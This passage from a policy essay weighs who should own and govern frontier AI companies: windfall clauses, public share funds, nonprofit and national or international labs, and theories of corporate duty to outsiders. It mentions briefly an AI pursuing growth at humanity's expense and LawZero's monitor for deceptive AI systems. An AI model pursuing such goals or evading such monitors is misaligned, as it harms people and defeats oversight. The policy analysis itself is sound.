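Another critic argued that profit corrupts companies from within, as in the tobacco industry, by influencing whom they hire and promote and what their staff persuade themselves to believe. Bostrom replied that government officials, university heads and charity executives misuse their positions too, so critics need a reason to think companies are worse. This is a good answer about executives who cheat their own shareholders, but a less convincing one about executives who serve their shareholders at the public's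 expense, as tobacco executives did when they played down the dangers of smoking. Having more shareholders would not have stopped them. Bostrom relies on the government's veto for such cases, so the model can be only as safe as the rules that come with it.

### Promising a windfall in advance

Companies can also share their profits with people who own no shares. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI developers bind themselves to give away part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. Profits would be measured as a share of the world's total output and divided into brackets, with a higher percentage owed on each successive bracket, as with income tax. In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion.

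| Profit as a share of world output | Rate on that slice | Size of the slice | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company would give away just under a tenth of its profit. At today's world output of roughly $120 trillion, a company would owe nothing until its annual profit reached about $120 billion, and would owe only about $11 billion on a profit of $1.2 trillion. The clause is therefore a kind of insurance against one extreme outcome, and would raise little from an AI industry that was very successful but fell short of that extreme.

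Signing costs a company little as long as enormous profits look unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 would cost a company about $650 million in present value. The most generous corporate donor of 2015 gave away roughly two-thirds of that amount that year. At a 20% chance, the cost would be $13 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues also rely on the low expected cost to argue that directors may lawfully sign, so the promise becomes harder to make as investors grow more confident of enormous profits.

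O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes might be better overall. But a company can sign the clause without waiting for a political majority, and the money can go to people in any country, whereas governments spend most of their tax revenue at home. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the clause as a middle way, prompted by concern that taxes may not be enough if a few developers capture most of the profit. It also argues for sharing the profit because the models owe their abilities to centuries of other people's work.

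A company might still use creative accounting to avoid payment, or simply refuse to pay, and one earning 2% of the world's output could afford good lawyers to help it. O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting would help with the first problem but doubt that the clause alone could solve the second. Even a company that paid in full would still have the same reasons to release a model early, because it would keep at least half of every extra dollar. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the schedule that way so that signatories would always want to earn more.

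### Shares held on the public's behalf

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. Alaska built its fund from oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend from it. The fund is worth $91 billion (Fortune, 2026). In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a similar fund for AI that would give every American citizen a stake, including those who own no investments (Thubron, 2026). Sam Altman later floated the idea that each leading AI company should give the US government 5% of its equity, according to Moon (2026).

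Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 would make the largest AI companies hand over half their stock to a public fund. A commission of seven, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the shares' votes to block decisions that hurt Americans. His Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual payout would give everyone in America more than $1,000, which is correct for a population of about 340 million. A 5% stake in the same companies would be worth $700 billion and, at the same payout rate, would give each person about $100 a year.

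Public shares could work as insurance for workers. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* argues that wealth will increasingly go to people who own the machines as the value of human labour falls. If so, a fund holding these shares would pay the most when AI had displaced the most jobs. It would pay less if AI disappointed, but then more people would still have their wages. But it would pay nothing to workers in other countries who lost their jobs to the same models.

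Sanders's office says that companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. Taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares, but the dividends would shrink along with the fund. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), whose headline wrongly describes the yearly payment as monthly, adds that the bill itself would probably lower the companies' value. The bill also covers companies such as Nvidia, Tesla and Dell, and lets the government take more shares whenever a company issues new ones, so that its stake stays at half. The Hoover Institution contrasts this with Norway's fund, which the state built from petroleum revenue without taking anyone's shares. Under Bostrom's model, the government would promise not to take shares as Sanders proposes, though it could buy them at the market price or accept them as a gift.

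Even a small stake gives the government a financial interest in companies it regulates. The Trump administration has acquired stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, told CBS News that the government might favour the companies it partly owns over their competitors.

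In the earlier example of a developer that could earn $2 billion by skipping a test, a government with 5% of the shares would gain $100 million, while the extra expected damage would be $4 billion. An honest government would still require the test. The danger comes from officials who care more about next year's dividend than about an accident that may never happen, and companies that know this. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation.

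Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, favours limited public stakes and describes small, non-voting ones whose returns would go into a separate fund instead of the general budget. This arrangement would reduce the temptation to use the shares for political ends, but the public would give up its only direct say in what the companies do.

### Would diversified shareholders want more caution?

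An investor who owns shares in every company might want an AI developer to be more careful than its managers do. Bostrom mentions that investors unsure which developer will win could buy shares in all of them. Such investors gain nothing when one developer takes business from another, and they lose money when an AI accident damages their other holdings.

Suppose the same developer, with $50 billion to lose, could delay release for testing. The delay would cost it $2 billion in profit and lower the chance of a $500 billion disaster by 0.8 percentage points. Suppose also that $1.2 billion of that profit would go to rivals, and that $200 billion of the damage would fall on other listed companies. For an investor with an equal share of every company, waiting would cost those companies $0.8 billion in total and save them an expected $2 billion (0.8% of their combined $250 billion in potential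 losses). The investor would prefer to wait, although the developer alone would release.

Using the earlier notation, let K be the loss to other companies in the portfolio and q the fraction of the forgone profit that rivals pick up. Waiting pays the diversified investor when r × (L + K) > (1 − q) × π. Harm to people affects this calculation only if it reduces some company's profits. The investor would favour an early release, however many people it hurt, if less than $50 billion of the damage fell on other companies. The investor would also favour one if the delay cost business customers more than $1.2 billion.

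Diversification can encourage risk-taking too. A founder whose whole fortune is in one company may refuse a gamble with an even chance of tripling its value or bankrupting it. A fund that owns a hundred such companies would accept, because its gains on the winners would exceed its losses on the rest. Diversified investors therefore tend to want a company to take more risk if only that company could fail, but less if its failure would damage the whole economy. They may also want less competition than customers do. The economists José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that overlapping ownership had raised American air fares by 3% to 7%, though other economists dispute this.

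Diversified investors also need a way to make a developer act on their wishes, and the share price doesn't give them one. Anthropic's share price depends on what Anthropic is likely to earn. If a delay helps the rest of the market at Anthropic's expense, its shares fall, even if every shareholder is better off overall. Investors could vote for the delay, but at Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX the founders can outvote them.

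A public fund with half the votes in every American developer could make them all wait at once, though no company would dare to wait alone. Sanders's commission would have nearly that power. But it could also use its votes to rush a release before an election, and it would have no votes in Chinese companies.

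## Taking advanced AI out of for-profit hands

Under Sanders's bill, a public fund would own half of each AI company, but the companies would still exist to make money. Others want to end that, arguing that the people who control an organisation should have no right to its profits when outsiders can't check the quality of its work and its mistakes could harm everyone. They disagree about whether control should go to a charity's board, a government or a group of governments.

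### Contract failure

The theory behind this claim comes from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, who tried to explain in 1980 why nonprofits thrive in some trades and hardly exist in others. He attributed this to contract failure, which occurs when buyers can't tell good work from bad and so can't protect themselves by contract. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the example of famine relief abroad. Donors never see whether the food arrives, so a for-profit relief company could deliver less and keep the difference. The nondistribution constraint bars a nonprofit's managers from keeping that money, so donors have more reason to trust a nonprofit.

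Suppose it costs $100 to feed a family properly, and skimping saves $40. An owner could pocket the whole $40, while a nonprofit's manager might get only $5 worth of benefit, through a nicer office or shorter days. If cheating troubles each of them as much as losing $20 would, the owner cheats and the manager doesn't. More generally, let d be the saving, θ the fraction of it that the person in control can enjoy, and k the dollar equivalent of that person's guilt and fear of exposure. The person cheats when θ × d > k, and the nondistribution constraint discourages cheating by lowering θ.

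*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) rejects this comparison because poor work takes less effort as well as less money, so a self-interested nonprofit manager also gains from it, even if an owner would gain more. This amounts to setting k at zero, so that any θ above zero causes cheating. But most people have some conscience and some fear of being caught, so a smaller temptation should make them cheat less. It is harder to answer the article's other argument, that the nonprofit form alone tells buyers little because dishonest providers can adopt it as easily as honest ones.

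The law professors Cathy Hwang and Dorothy Lund raise a different doubt in *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). Patients can't easily judge a dentist's work, yet most dental practices are for-profit. Hwang and Lund think nonprofit businesses succeed when a clear and specific purpose motivates the staff and lets outsiders hold the business to it, and benefiting humanity is hardly a specific purpose.

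Hansmann's theory also needs an extra step before it fits AI. It concerns organisations that cheat their customers or donors, whereas the worst AI accidents would hurt people who are neither. The nondistribution constraint also removes only one of the reasons to rush a release. In the earlier example, a developer could earn $2 billion by releasing a model without further testing, which would make an owner with a tenth of the shares $200 million richer. A nonprofit's director would receive none of that money but, like the OpenAI Foundation's directors, might still want it for the cause, and the laboratory's scientists might badly want to be first.

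### Nonprofit laboratories

OpenAI began in 2015 under the control of a nonprofit board, with donors instead of shareholders. Ebrahim's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* quotes a mission statement in which OpenAI aimed to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

The board had no good way to pay for computing. A nonprofit can accept gifts, spend its surplus or borrow, but it can't sell a share of its future profits. Lenders want steady income or assets they can seize, and a young laboratory has little of either. Hansmann argued that tax exemption could compensate nonprofits for their difficulty raising capital, but a laboratory that loses money owes no tax on profits anyway. OpenAI turned to investors in 2019. *Public Benefit and Private Profit* (2025) summarizes OpenAI's position as a claim that the public good requires more private profit than the law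 allows a tax-exempt charity.

Some of OpenAI's critics dispute that it had to build the strongest models. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, points out that OpenAI's charitable purpose concerns the effects of AGI on humanity, and that "building AGI is not its mission". On this reading, a nonprofit could test other developers' models or publish safety research at a fraction of the cost. But the founders argued that a laboratory working on weaker models would have little influence.

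LawZero, a nonprofit that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, is developing Scientist AI, a system with no goals of its own that estimates how likely a claim is to be true. The same system could estimate the chance that another AI's next action will do harm, and block the action if that chance is above a set limit, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). LawZero (2026) announced that its board includes Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and a former California Supreme Court judge.

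LawZero started with 15 staff and $30 million from donors, enough to run for about 18 months. In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million (about US$215 million), part of which will pay for its own computing centre in Canada. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reports that Canada is providing C$150 million and Germany €100 million.

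Bengio plans to prove the method first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a full-scale version. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes him as saying that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the system it monitors, so his plan only postpones the cost of frontier computing. LawZero has one advantage over OpenAI in 2015 because it doesn't need to take customers from private developers. They could adopt its guardrail themselves, or regulators could require them to.

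The new funding also makes LawZero more dependent on governments. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero chose the nonprofit form to insulate itself from "market and government pressures". Two governments are now its largest known funders. In LawZero's announcement of the grant (2026), Canada's AI minister spoke of building AI "on Canadian terms". Even if neither government gives orders, a laboratory with two main funders may hesitate to embarrass either of them.

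### The post-growth case for social ownership

LawZero would leave the existing companies as they are, but *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes converting the main laboratories into not-for-profit bodies under collective ownership. The paper draws on post-growth economics, which holds that rich countries should pursue wellbeing within environmental limits instead of ever-higher output. It argues that companies racing for profit in an economy devoted to growth will build AI that serves growth, even if every model does what its developer intends. It also proposes replacing maximising with "satisficing", which means reaching an adequate level of several things at once, such as health, employment and a stable climate, without pushing any of them to the extreme.

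The paper offers little evidence about ownership. It cites two earlier works for the claim that cooperatives and not-for-profit businesses are more likely than shareholder-owned corporations to meet people's real needs and respond to environmental problems. Both works are mainly conceptual, and neither compares AI laboratories. The paper's new analysis concerns other matters, such as how fast AI is improving and whether it threatens satisfying jobs.

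O'Neill and colleagues also fear that a superintelligent system trained on the idea of endless growth might pursue growth at humanity's expense. Eric So's experiments slightly support this concern, but they also suggest that a not-for-profit laboratory that still pursued growth might do no better than a company seeking profit.

O'Neill and colleagues recommend worker cooperatives, among other forms, but a cooperative doesn't meet the condition that those in control should have no right to the profits, because its members normally share them. If a cooperative of 5,000 people could earn $2 billion by skipping a test, each member would stand to gain $400,000. O'Neill and colleagues recognise a related problem, that AI affects all of humanity and not only the people who build it, so they also take national or international ownership seriously.

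Finally, they suggest that AGI could overcome the computational difficulty of planning an economy without prices. Hayek's objection was more about the local knowledge that planners don't receive than about calculation. An AI system that talks with billions of people might collect much of that knowledge, but a government with that system would also know an alarming amount about its citizens.

### Public AI as infrastructure

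A less drastic proposal, which supporters call public AI, is for governments to pay for computers, datasets and models that anyone can use, much as they pay for roads and libraries. The World Economic Forum's *Public AI infrastructure* (2025) compares this to building a second railway alongside the first, because public AI would operate alongside existing private services, whereas governments usually build infrastructure where private companies have left a gap. Schools, hospitals and small companies would have an alternative if private developers raised their prices or changed their terms.

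Open Future's *White Paper on Public AI* recommends shared datasets, one state-of-the-art open model and smaller specialised ones. Harvard's Ash Center wants democratic oversight of these projects and more technical staff inside government, so that agencies depend less on contractors.

Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) describes public AI efforts that nine governments, including Britain, India, Japan and the United States, have under way or planned. Most are small compared with the spending of one company, Anthropic, whose computing bill of nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 is about $109 million a day. The table compares some public efforts with that daily figure, using approximate exchange rates.

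| Public effort | Size | How long it would pay for Anthropic's computing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canadian and German grant to LawZero, 2026 | Up to C$300 million | 2 days |
| Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, 2025 | £225 million; 5,448 AI chips | 3 days |
| IndiaAI Mission, five years from 2024 | ₹104 billion | 11 days |
| European Union plan for AI "gigafactories", 2025 | €20 billion, partly private; about 100,000 chips per site | 7 months |

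Publicly funded models are smaller too. In September 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. As a rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter per token, so Apertus required about 6 × 10²⁴, roughly a sixteenth of the level at which California's frontier AI law begins to apply.

Supporters can reply that a public model doesn't have to outcompete private ones to be useful. A model a year or two behind the best could still translate official letters or summarise medical notes, and it would limit what private sellers could charge for such work. But it wouldn't make private developers any more careful with their strongest models. An open public model at the frontier would also add a risk, because its release couldn't be undone.

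### A national project

People who want to nationalise AI think the strongest systems are too dangerous to leave with private owners. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that shouldn't be "in the hands of oligarchs". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee quoted by O'Neill and colleagues, compares the present system to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

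A government can pay for computing on a scale that no charity can, because it can tax and borrow. But buying Anthropic alone would have cost about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, roughly 5% of annual American output. Governments can also gain influence more cheaply. Kalash expects few democracies to seize AI companies outright and argues that nationalisation has already begun through subsidies, export controls, government contracts and the allocation of computing power. India, for example, may take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support.

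Critics worry most about what a government would do with the technology. Companies can't imprison people or send armies against them, and a private developer can refuse to help a government that wants to. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. If the government had owned Anthropic, it wouldn't have needed the company's permission. But private ownership doesn't guarantee a refusal. OpenAI could justify government contracts as a source of income for its nonprofit's charitable work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters*.

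R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control, always on grounds such as safety, security and jobs. This pattern is a good reason to examine such calls closely, but it doesn't show that they are always wrong, since hardly anyone wants private companies to own nuclear weapons.

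But the nuclear precedent also shows that an owner with no interest in profit can harm outsiders and hide it. In the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission assured people living downwind of its Nevada test site that they were safe, while secrecy kept them from learning what officials knew about the fallout. Many later developed cancer, and in 1990 Congress apologised and set up a compensation scheme. The commission also both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress broke it up in the mid-1970s.

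A government that owned AI companies would have similar conflicts of interest, because it would be their shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once, as Kalash warns. Politicians can also become attached to a good investment. Dolan reports in *Automatic for the people?* that the American government's 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel rose in value from $10 billion to $50 billion in less than a year, and that Donald Trump said he "should have asked for more".

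*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes safeguards inside the project. Specialised auditors would examine how the project manages risk. Another team, independent of the managers responsible for reducing the risks, would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each stage of development. The project would also prepare detailed plans for several emergencies, including an attempt by insiders to seize power. These measures would probably catch a careless manager. They would do less to stop a president who could dismiss the auditors, so the project would also need checks by people the president can't dismiss, such as judges, legislators or other governments.

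### An international laboratory

An international project would give other governments a formal say. In September 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a world body to oversee the AI industry, TVN24 reports. Some people would go further and have governments build the most advanced AI together.

One model is CERN, the European physics laboratory, which O'Neill and colleagues mention. Its member states pay broadly in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote on its council. Its founding convention forbids military work and requires CERN to publish its results, which would address the worries about coercion and secrecy. But publishing everything about the strongest AI models would also help criminals and hostile states. CERN's budget of roughly $1.5 billion a year would cover Anthropic's computing for about two weeks, so an AI laboratory would need far larger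 contributions.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests a more commercial precedent. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a worldwide system of communications satellites. Members invested capital, paid to use the satellites and received a return on their investment. COMSAT, a private company that the American government had set up, managed the system, and other companies competed to build the equipment. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but fourteen important kinds of decision required another 12.5% from other members, so it couldn't make those decisions without some European support. Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

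Intelsat gave governments control without removing profit. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes an AI version that would do the same. Governments and companies would buy shares in the project, which would hire one or more existing developers. To stay ahead of everyone else, it would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise take place. Forethought expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade even without such a project. Governments could help by ordering chips years in advance and commissioning power plants.

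The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and eight other founders, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed to the project's rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could usually make them alone. Releasing a model would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

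Companies could own shares but not vote, so the way the treaty counts votes matters a great deal. If companies bought the whole 23% and nobody voted those shares, America would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, just over two-thirds. Only the other founders could then stop America from releasing a model.

To make it harder for America to break the agreement, half the project's computing would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut the data centres down. If engineers can find a way, the project would also encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree to unlock them.

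Under the plan, members would also ban frontier training outside the project, including by the private rivals that most public projects would leave in place. Countries that stayed out but stopped such training would receive shares and cheap access to the models, while those that refused would lose all AI-related trade with members. With no competitor close behind, the project could pause for months if a test revealed something alarming. But the monopoly would also mean that nobody outside the project could build a comparable system if its members misused theirs. Forethought tentatively prefers this plan to the other feasible options, but its main concerns include concentration of power and slow, poor decisions. China might also refuse to join and continue its own programme.

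Intelsat itself became a private, for-profit company in 2001. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables had taken much of its business, and after the Cold War the United States had less political reason to support it.

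## What does a company owe people who own none of it?

People who disagree about who should own or regulate AI companies often also disagree about whether a manager may give up profit to protect people who own no part of the company, and whether there is ever a duty to do so. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have argued about this older moral question for decades, mostly without AI in mind.

A hypothetical case shows where they differ. A company is about to release a garden weedkiller. Its own tests show that the product seeps into nearby wells, where it will cause $60 million in illness and cleanup costs. Another formula would do no damage but costs more to make. Customers like both equally and would pay the same price for either. The original formula is legal because the rules cover only older chemicals, and the neighbours could never prove in court whose product had contaminated their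 water.

| Formula | Profit | Damage to neighbours | Profit minus damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | $150 million | $60 million | $90 million |
| Safer | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |

### Friedman's argument

In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), an essay for The New York Times, the economist Milton Friedman made the best-known case for selling the original formula. His argument has four main premises:

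1. A manager works for the company's owners and must run it as they wish. They will usually want as much money as possible, within the law and ethical custom.
2. A manager who gives up profit for a social aim is spending other people's money. It comes from shareholders if returns fall, from customers if prices rise and from employees if wages drop.
3. Taking people's money for a public purpose amounts to taxing them. In a democracy that is a job for government, which voters, legislators and courts can hold in check.
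4. Owners, customers and employees remain free to support the cause with their own money, and citizens can vote for a law.

On this view, a manager who chooses the safer formula taxes the shareholders $50 million and spends the money on neighbours they never agreed to help.

Friedman also doubted that managers would spend the money well, since companies don't choose them for their expertise on inflation or poverty. This objection is strong when a weedkiller company wants to reform the local schools, but weak when it wants to make its own weedkiller safer, because its chemists know more about the danger than any official does.

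The first premise leaves owners free to choose a purpose other than profit. Friedman accepted that they may set up a company to run a hospital, for example, and that its manager should then serve that purpose. He also had no objection to a sole owner giving up profit, because the money is the owner's. By the same reasoning, a founder who writes a public purpose into the charter before selling any shares does not wrong later shareholders, because they knew what they were buying.

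The first two premises could be true under any government, but the other two require an effective one. If the law made the company pay for the wells, the original formula would earn only $90 million, and the manager would choose the safer one because it was more profitable. Without such a law, the company shifts $60 million of its costs onto the neighbours. If the manager's generosity counts as a tax on shareholders, then the contamination is also a tax, on neighbours who never voted for it either. Friedman himself based the case for markets on unanimity, meaning that everyone who takes part benefits or can stay out, and neither is true of the neighbours.

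Friedman argued that people who want managers to act because politics is too slow have failed to persuade their fellow citizens, and are trying to get by undemocratic means what they couldn't get democratically. This is a fair reply if legislators debated the weedkiller and decided to allow it. It is weak if they have never heard of it, and weaker still if the company kept its test results to itself or paid lobbyists to block a bill. Friedman required companies to compete openly and without fraud, but in the essay he didn't discuss how far they may go in shaping the rules they compete under.

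His mention of ethical custom complicates matters further. Many people would say that custom already forbids knowingly contaminating a neighbour's well, in which case even his manager must choose the safer formula. He didn't explain how to tell what custom requires, and there may be no custom yet for a new kind of product.

### Owners who want more than money

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales accept that managers should serve the owners but deny that owners want only money. Shareholders are ordinary people, some of whom pay extra for electric cars or free-range chicken. They may want the companies they own to give up some profit for similar reasons.

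Friedman's followers can reply that such shareholders should collect their profits and give them to a good cause. This works for charity, because if a company can give $1 million to a school, its shareholders can give the money themselves. It fails when the profit and the harm come from the same act. In the weedkiller case, the extra $50 million wouldn't cover the damage to the wells. Hart and Zingales give the example of Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. Shareholders who worry about shootings may achieve more by stopping the sales than by donating the profits to gun control. Trinity Church, a Walmart shareholder, sought a vote on a proposal for the board to oversee sales of products that especially endanger the public.

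Hart and Zingales conclude that Friedman is right only if people can separate the harm from the profit in this way, or if laws already make companies bear the full cost of the harm they do. Otherwise the manager should ask the shareholders. In their model, each shareholder gives harm to others a weight λ, from 0 (no concern) to 1 (as much concern as for profit). If d is the damage, a shareholder votes for the safer formula when:

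λ > (profit from the original formula − profit from the safer one) / d

The weedkiller figures are from their example, multiplied by a million. The threshold is 50/60, so a shareholder must count each dollar of the neighbours' losses as at least 83 cents. If the damage were $200 million, just over 25 cents would be enough. Votes are therefore most likely to prevent harms that are large compared with the profit.

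Takeovers can undo such a vote. Suppose most shareholders favour the safer formula, which makes the company worth $100 million. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 million, plans to switch to the original formula, which would make the company worth $150 million, and warns that anyone who holds out will get less later. Each small shareholder knows their own decision won't settle the outcome, so they all sell, and the bidder makes $30 million. Nobody has a similar reason to do the reverse, because a buyer who wanted to clean up the company would pay $150 million for a company that would then be worth $100 million. Hart and Zingales call this tendency amoral drift. They accept that American law has made such takeovers much harder, but they think some drift continues because directors and fund managers wrongly believe they have a duty to maximise the share price.

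In Hart and Zingales's model, competition doesn't always make matters worse. Suppose the company sells 10 million bottles of weedkiller at $20 each, and a bottle costs $5 to make with the original formula and $10 with the safer one. If competitors push the price down to $8, the company can't sell the safer version without a loss, and the original earns only $30 million. A shareholder who gives the neighbours' losses a weight of more than one-half would then vote to stop selling weedkiller. Managers and workers may disagree if the company's survival is at stake. And if a single careless rival would take over all the customers, stopping might not save any wells. Hart and Zingales ask whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway, and leave the question open.

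*The New Corporate Governance* (2022) points to a dramatic rise in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, sometimes at the expense of market value, which suggests that at least some owners want more than money. But its theory gives the neighbours no claim of their own. If most shareholders count the neighbours' losses at half their value, they vote to approve the contamination.

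### Stakeholders, and promises to them

The management scholar R. Edward Freeman gave a company's neighbours a claim on it that doesn't depend on the shareholders' sympathy. In 1984 he defined a company's stakeholders as anyone who can affect or is affected by the achievement of its purpose. He and William Evan later argued that managers owe duties to all of them, partly because of Kant's principle that nobody should be treated merely as a means to other people's ends. They also suggested giving stakeholders seats on the board.

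Freeman's manager would talk to the neighbours before the release and look for a solution that suits everyone. The safer formula might be one, since it would earn as much as the original if customers who learned about the wells would pay $5 more a bottle for it. If they won't, the manager must choose between the shareholders' $50 million and the neighbours' $60 million. Michael Jensen's objection to serving several goals without a rule for choosing between them applies here too.

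In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2021), the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita share Freeman's concern for outsiders but think his remedy harms them. Their main evidence comes from company sales governed by laws that most American states passed in the 1980s and 1990s, partly because managers who feared takeovers lobbied for them. These laws let directors consider employees, customers and communities when negotiating a sale. With Kobi Kastiel, Bebchuk and Tallarita studied more than a hundred such sales. They found that company leaders negotiated gains for shareholders and themselves, but generally got nothing for employees, suppliers, local communities or the environment.

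Bebchuk and Tallarita examined a 2019 statement in which the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, promised to deliver value to all stakeholders. Most of the chief executives signed without asking their boards, which suggests they didn't expect to change much. Bebchuk and Tallarita attribute this to incentives, since corporate leaders' pay and careers depend largely on how well they serve shareholders.

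Such promises can also do damage. They give managers an excuse for poor results, and they may persuade the public that new laws are unnecessary. In the weedkiller case, a pledge to respect the neighbours might lead legislators to drop a bill on well water, leaving the manager free to sell the original formula. Bebchuk and Tallarita would rather protect outsiders through regulation and taxes.

The economist Colin Mayer objected that Bebchuk and Tallarita had asked which arrangement is most profitable, when they should have asked which is best for society. They replied that they were asking the same question, and their article supports this. A better objection is that the laws they studied allowed directors to consider people other than shareholders but still let shareholders elect the directors, so we can't tell from the sales what directors would do if somebody else chose them. Bebchuk and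 Tallarita consider changing how companies elect and pay their leaders, but expect this to be difficult and costly. Their claim that companies' promises delay legislation is plausible but hard to test. A company that keeps its promise could also make a law easier to pass, by showing that its rivals could afford to comply.

Giving stakeholders more power doesn't necessarily help outsiders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against their shareholders but gave employees and cloud-computing suppliers large stakes in future profits. It calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they have an investor's interest in profit and can also cripple the company by leaving. The chapter suggests, while acknowledging that this is speculation, that employees and Microsoft forced OpenAI's board to take Sam Altman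 back in 2023. Outsiders, such as the neighbours of a weedkiller factory, don't have this leverage.

### Profit without exploiting market failures

The philosopher Joseph Heath argues that society lets managers pursue profit because doing so is efficient in a market that meets the conditions of the first welfare theorem. This efficiency excuses managers from some of the consideration that people normally owe each other, but the excuse no longer applies when the market fails. Richard Endörfer and Louis Larue (2022), in *What’s the Point of Efficiency?*, sum up Heath's rule as "Do not exploit market failures."

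Under this rule, the manager may charge whatever customers will pay and drive weaker competitors out of business, and needn't give anything to charity. But the manager may not sell the original formula, even if doing so is legal, because it earns the extra $50 million only by leaving the neighbours to pay for the damage. The rule also answers Friedman's complaint about taxation, because a manager who turns down the $50 million takes nothing that the shareholders had a right to. Unlike Hart and Zingales's vote, the rule protects the neighbours even if the shareholders don't care about them.

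Endörfer and Larue object that the rule permits severe harm even in a perfect market. In their example, Ann grows red apples and has no savings. When blue apples come into fashion, the price of red ones collapses and Ann starves, while Bob, who grows blue apples, does well. No market has failed, so nobody has a reason under Heath's rule to help her. Heath can reply that the government could tax Bob to support Ann. But he favours efficiency because it appeals to mutual benefit, and the tax would help Ann at Bob's expense. The weedkiller company could likewise follow the rule, sell the safer formula, and still ruin people who pull weeds for a living.

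Their other main objection is that no real market is perfect, and a manager who tried to make only the trades that would take place in a perfect one would need information that nobody has. Heath also offers a less demanding test, that an exchange should benefit the people who make it. But the original formula passes this test, because the company and its customers both benefit and the neighbours aren't part of the exchange.

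Endörfer and Larue propose, as a compromise, that companies may make any mutually beneficial trade as long as they don't discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, or exploit market failures that will foreseeably cause significant harm. The weedkiller manager has read the test results, so under this rule he or she must choose the safer formula. Managers need to act only on what they can reasonably know, which makes this the most usable of these rules. It is harder to apply when a harm is enormous but unlikely, because people can disagree about whether such a harm is foreseeable.

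### Good decisions and the right to make them

Critics of profit often treat two objections as one. The first is that the profit motive leads managers to choose badly. The second is that private owners have no right to make certain decisions for everybody, even if they choose well. A manager who voluntarily chooses the safer formula answers only the first. The neighbours still depend on the manager's goodwill for safe water, and they can neither appeal against the decision nor vote the manager out. If a legislature allowed the original formula after a fair debate, the second objection would be much weaker, but the wells would still be contaminated.

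| View | What the manager does | Who decides how much harm is acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit within law and custom | Sells the original formula unless law or custom forbids it | Legislators |
| Shareholder welfare | Asks the owners | Shareholders, in proportion to their shares |
| Stakeholder theory | Looks for a solution with everyone affected | The manager, if they can't agree |
| Market failures approach | Sells the safer formula | The manager's conscience, where the law is missing |

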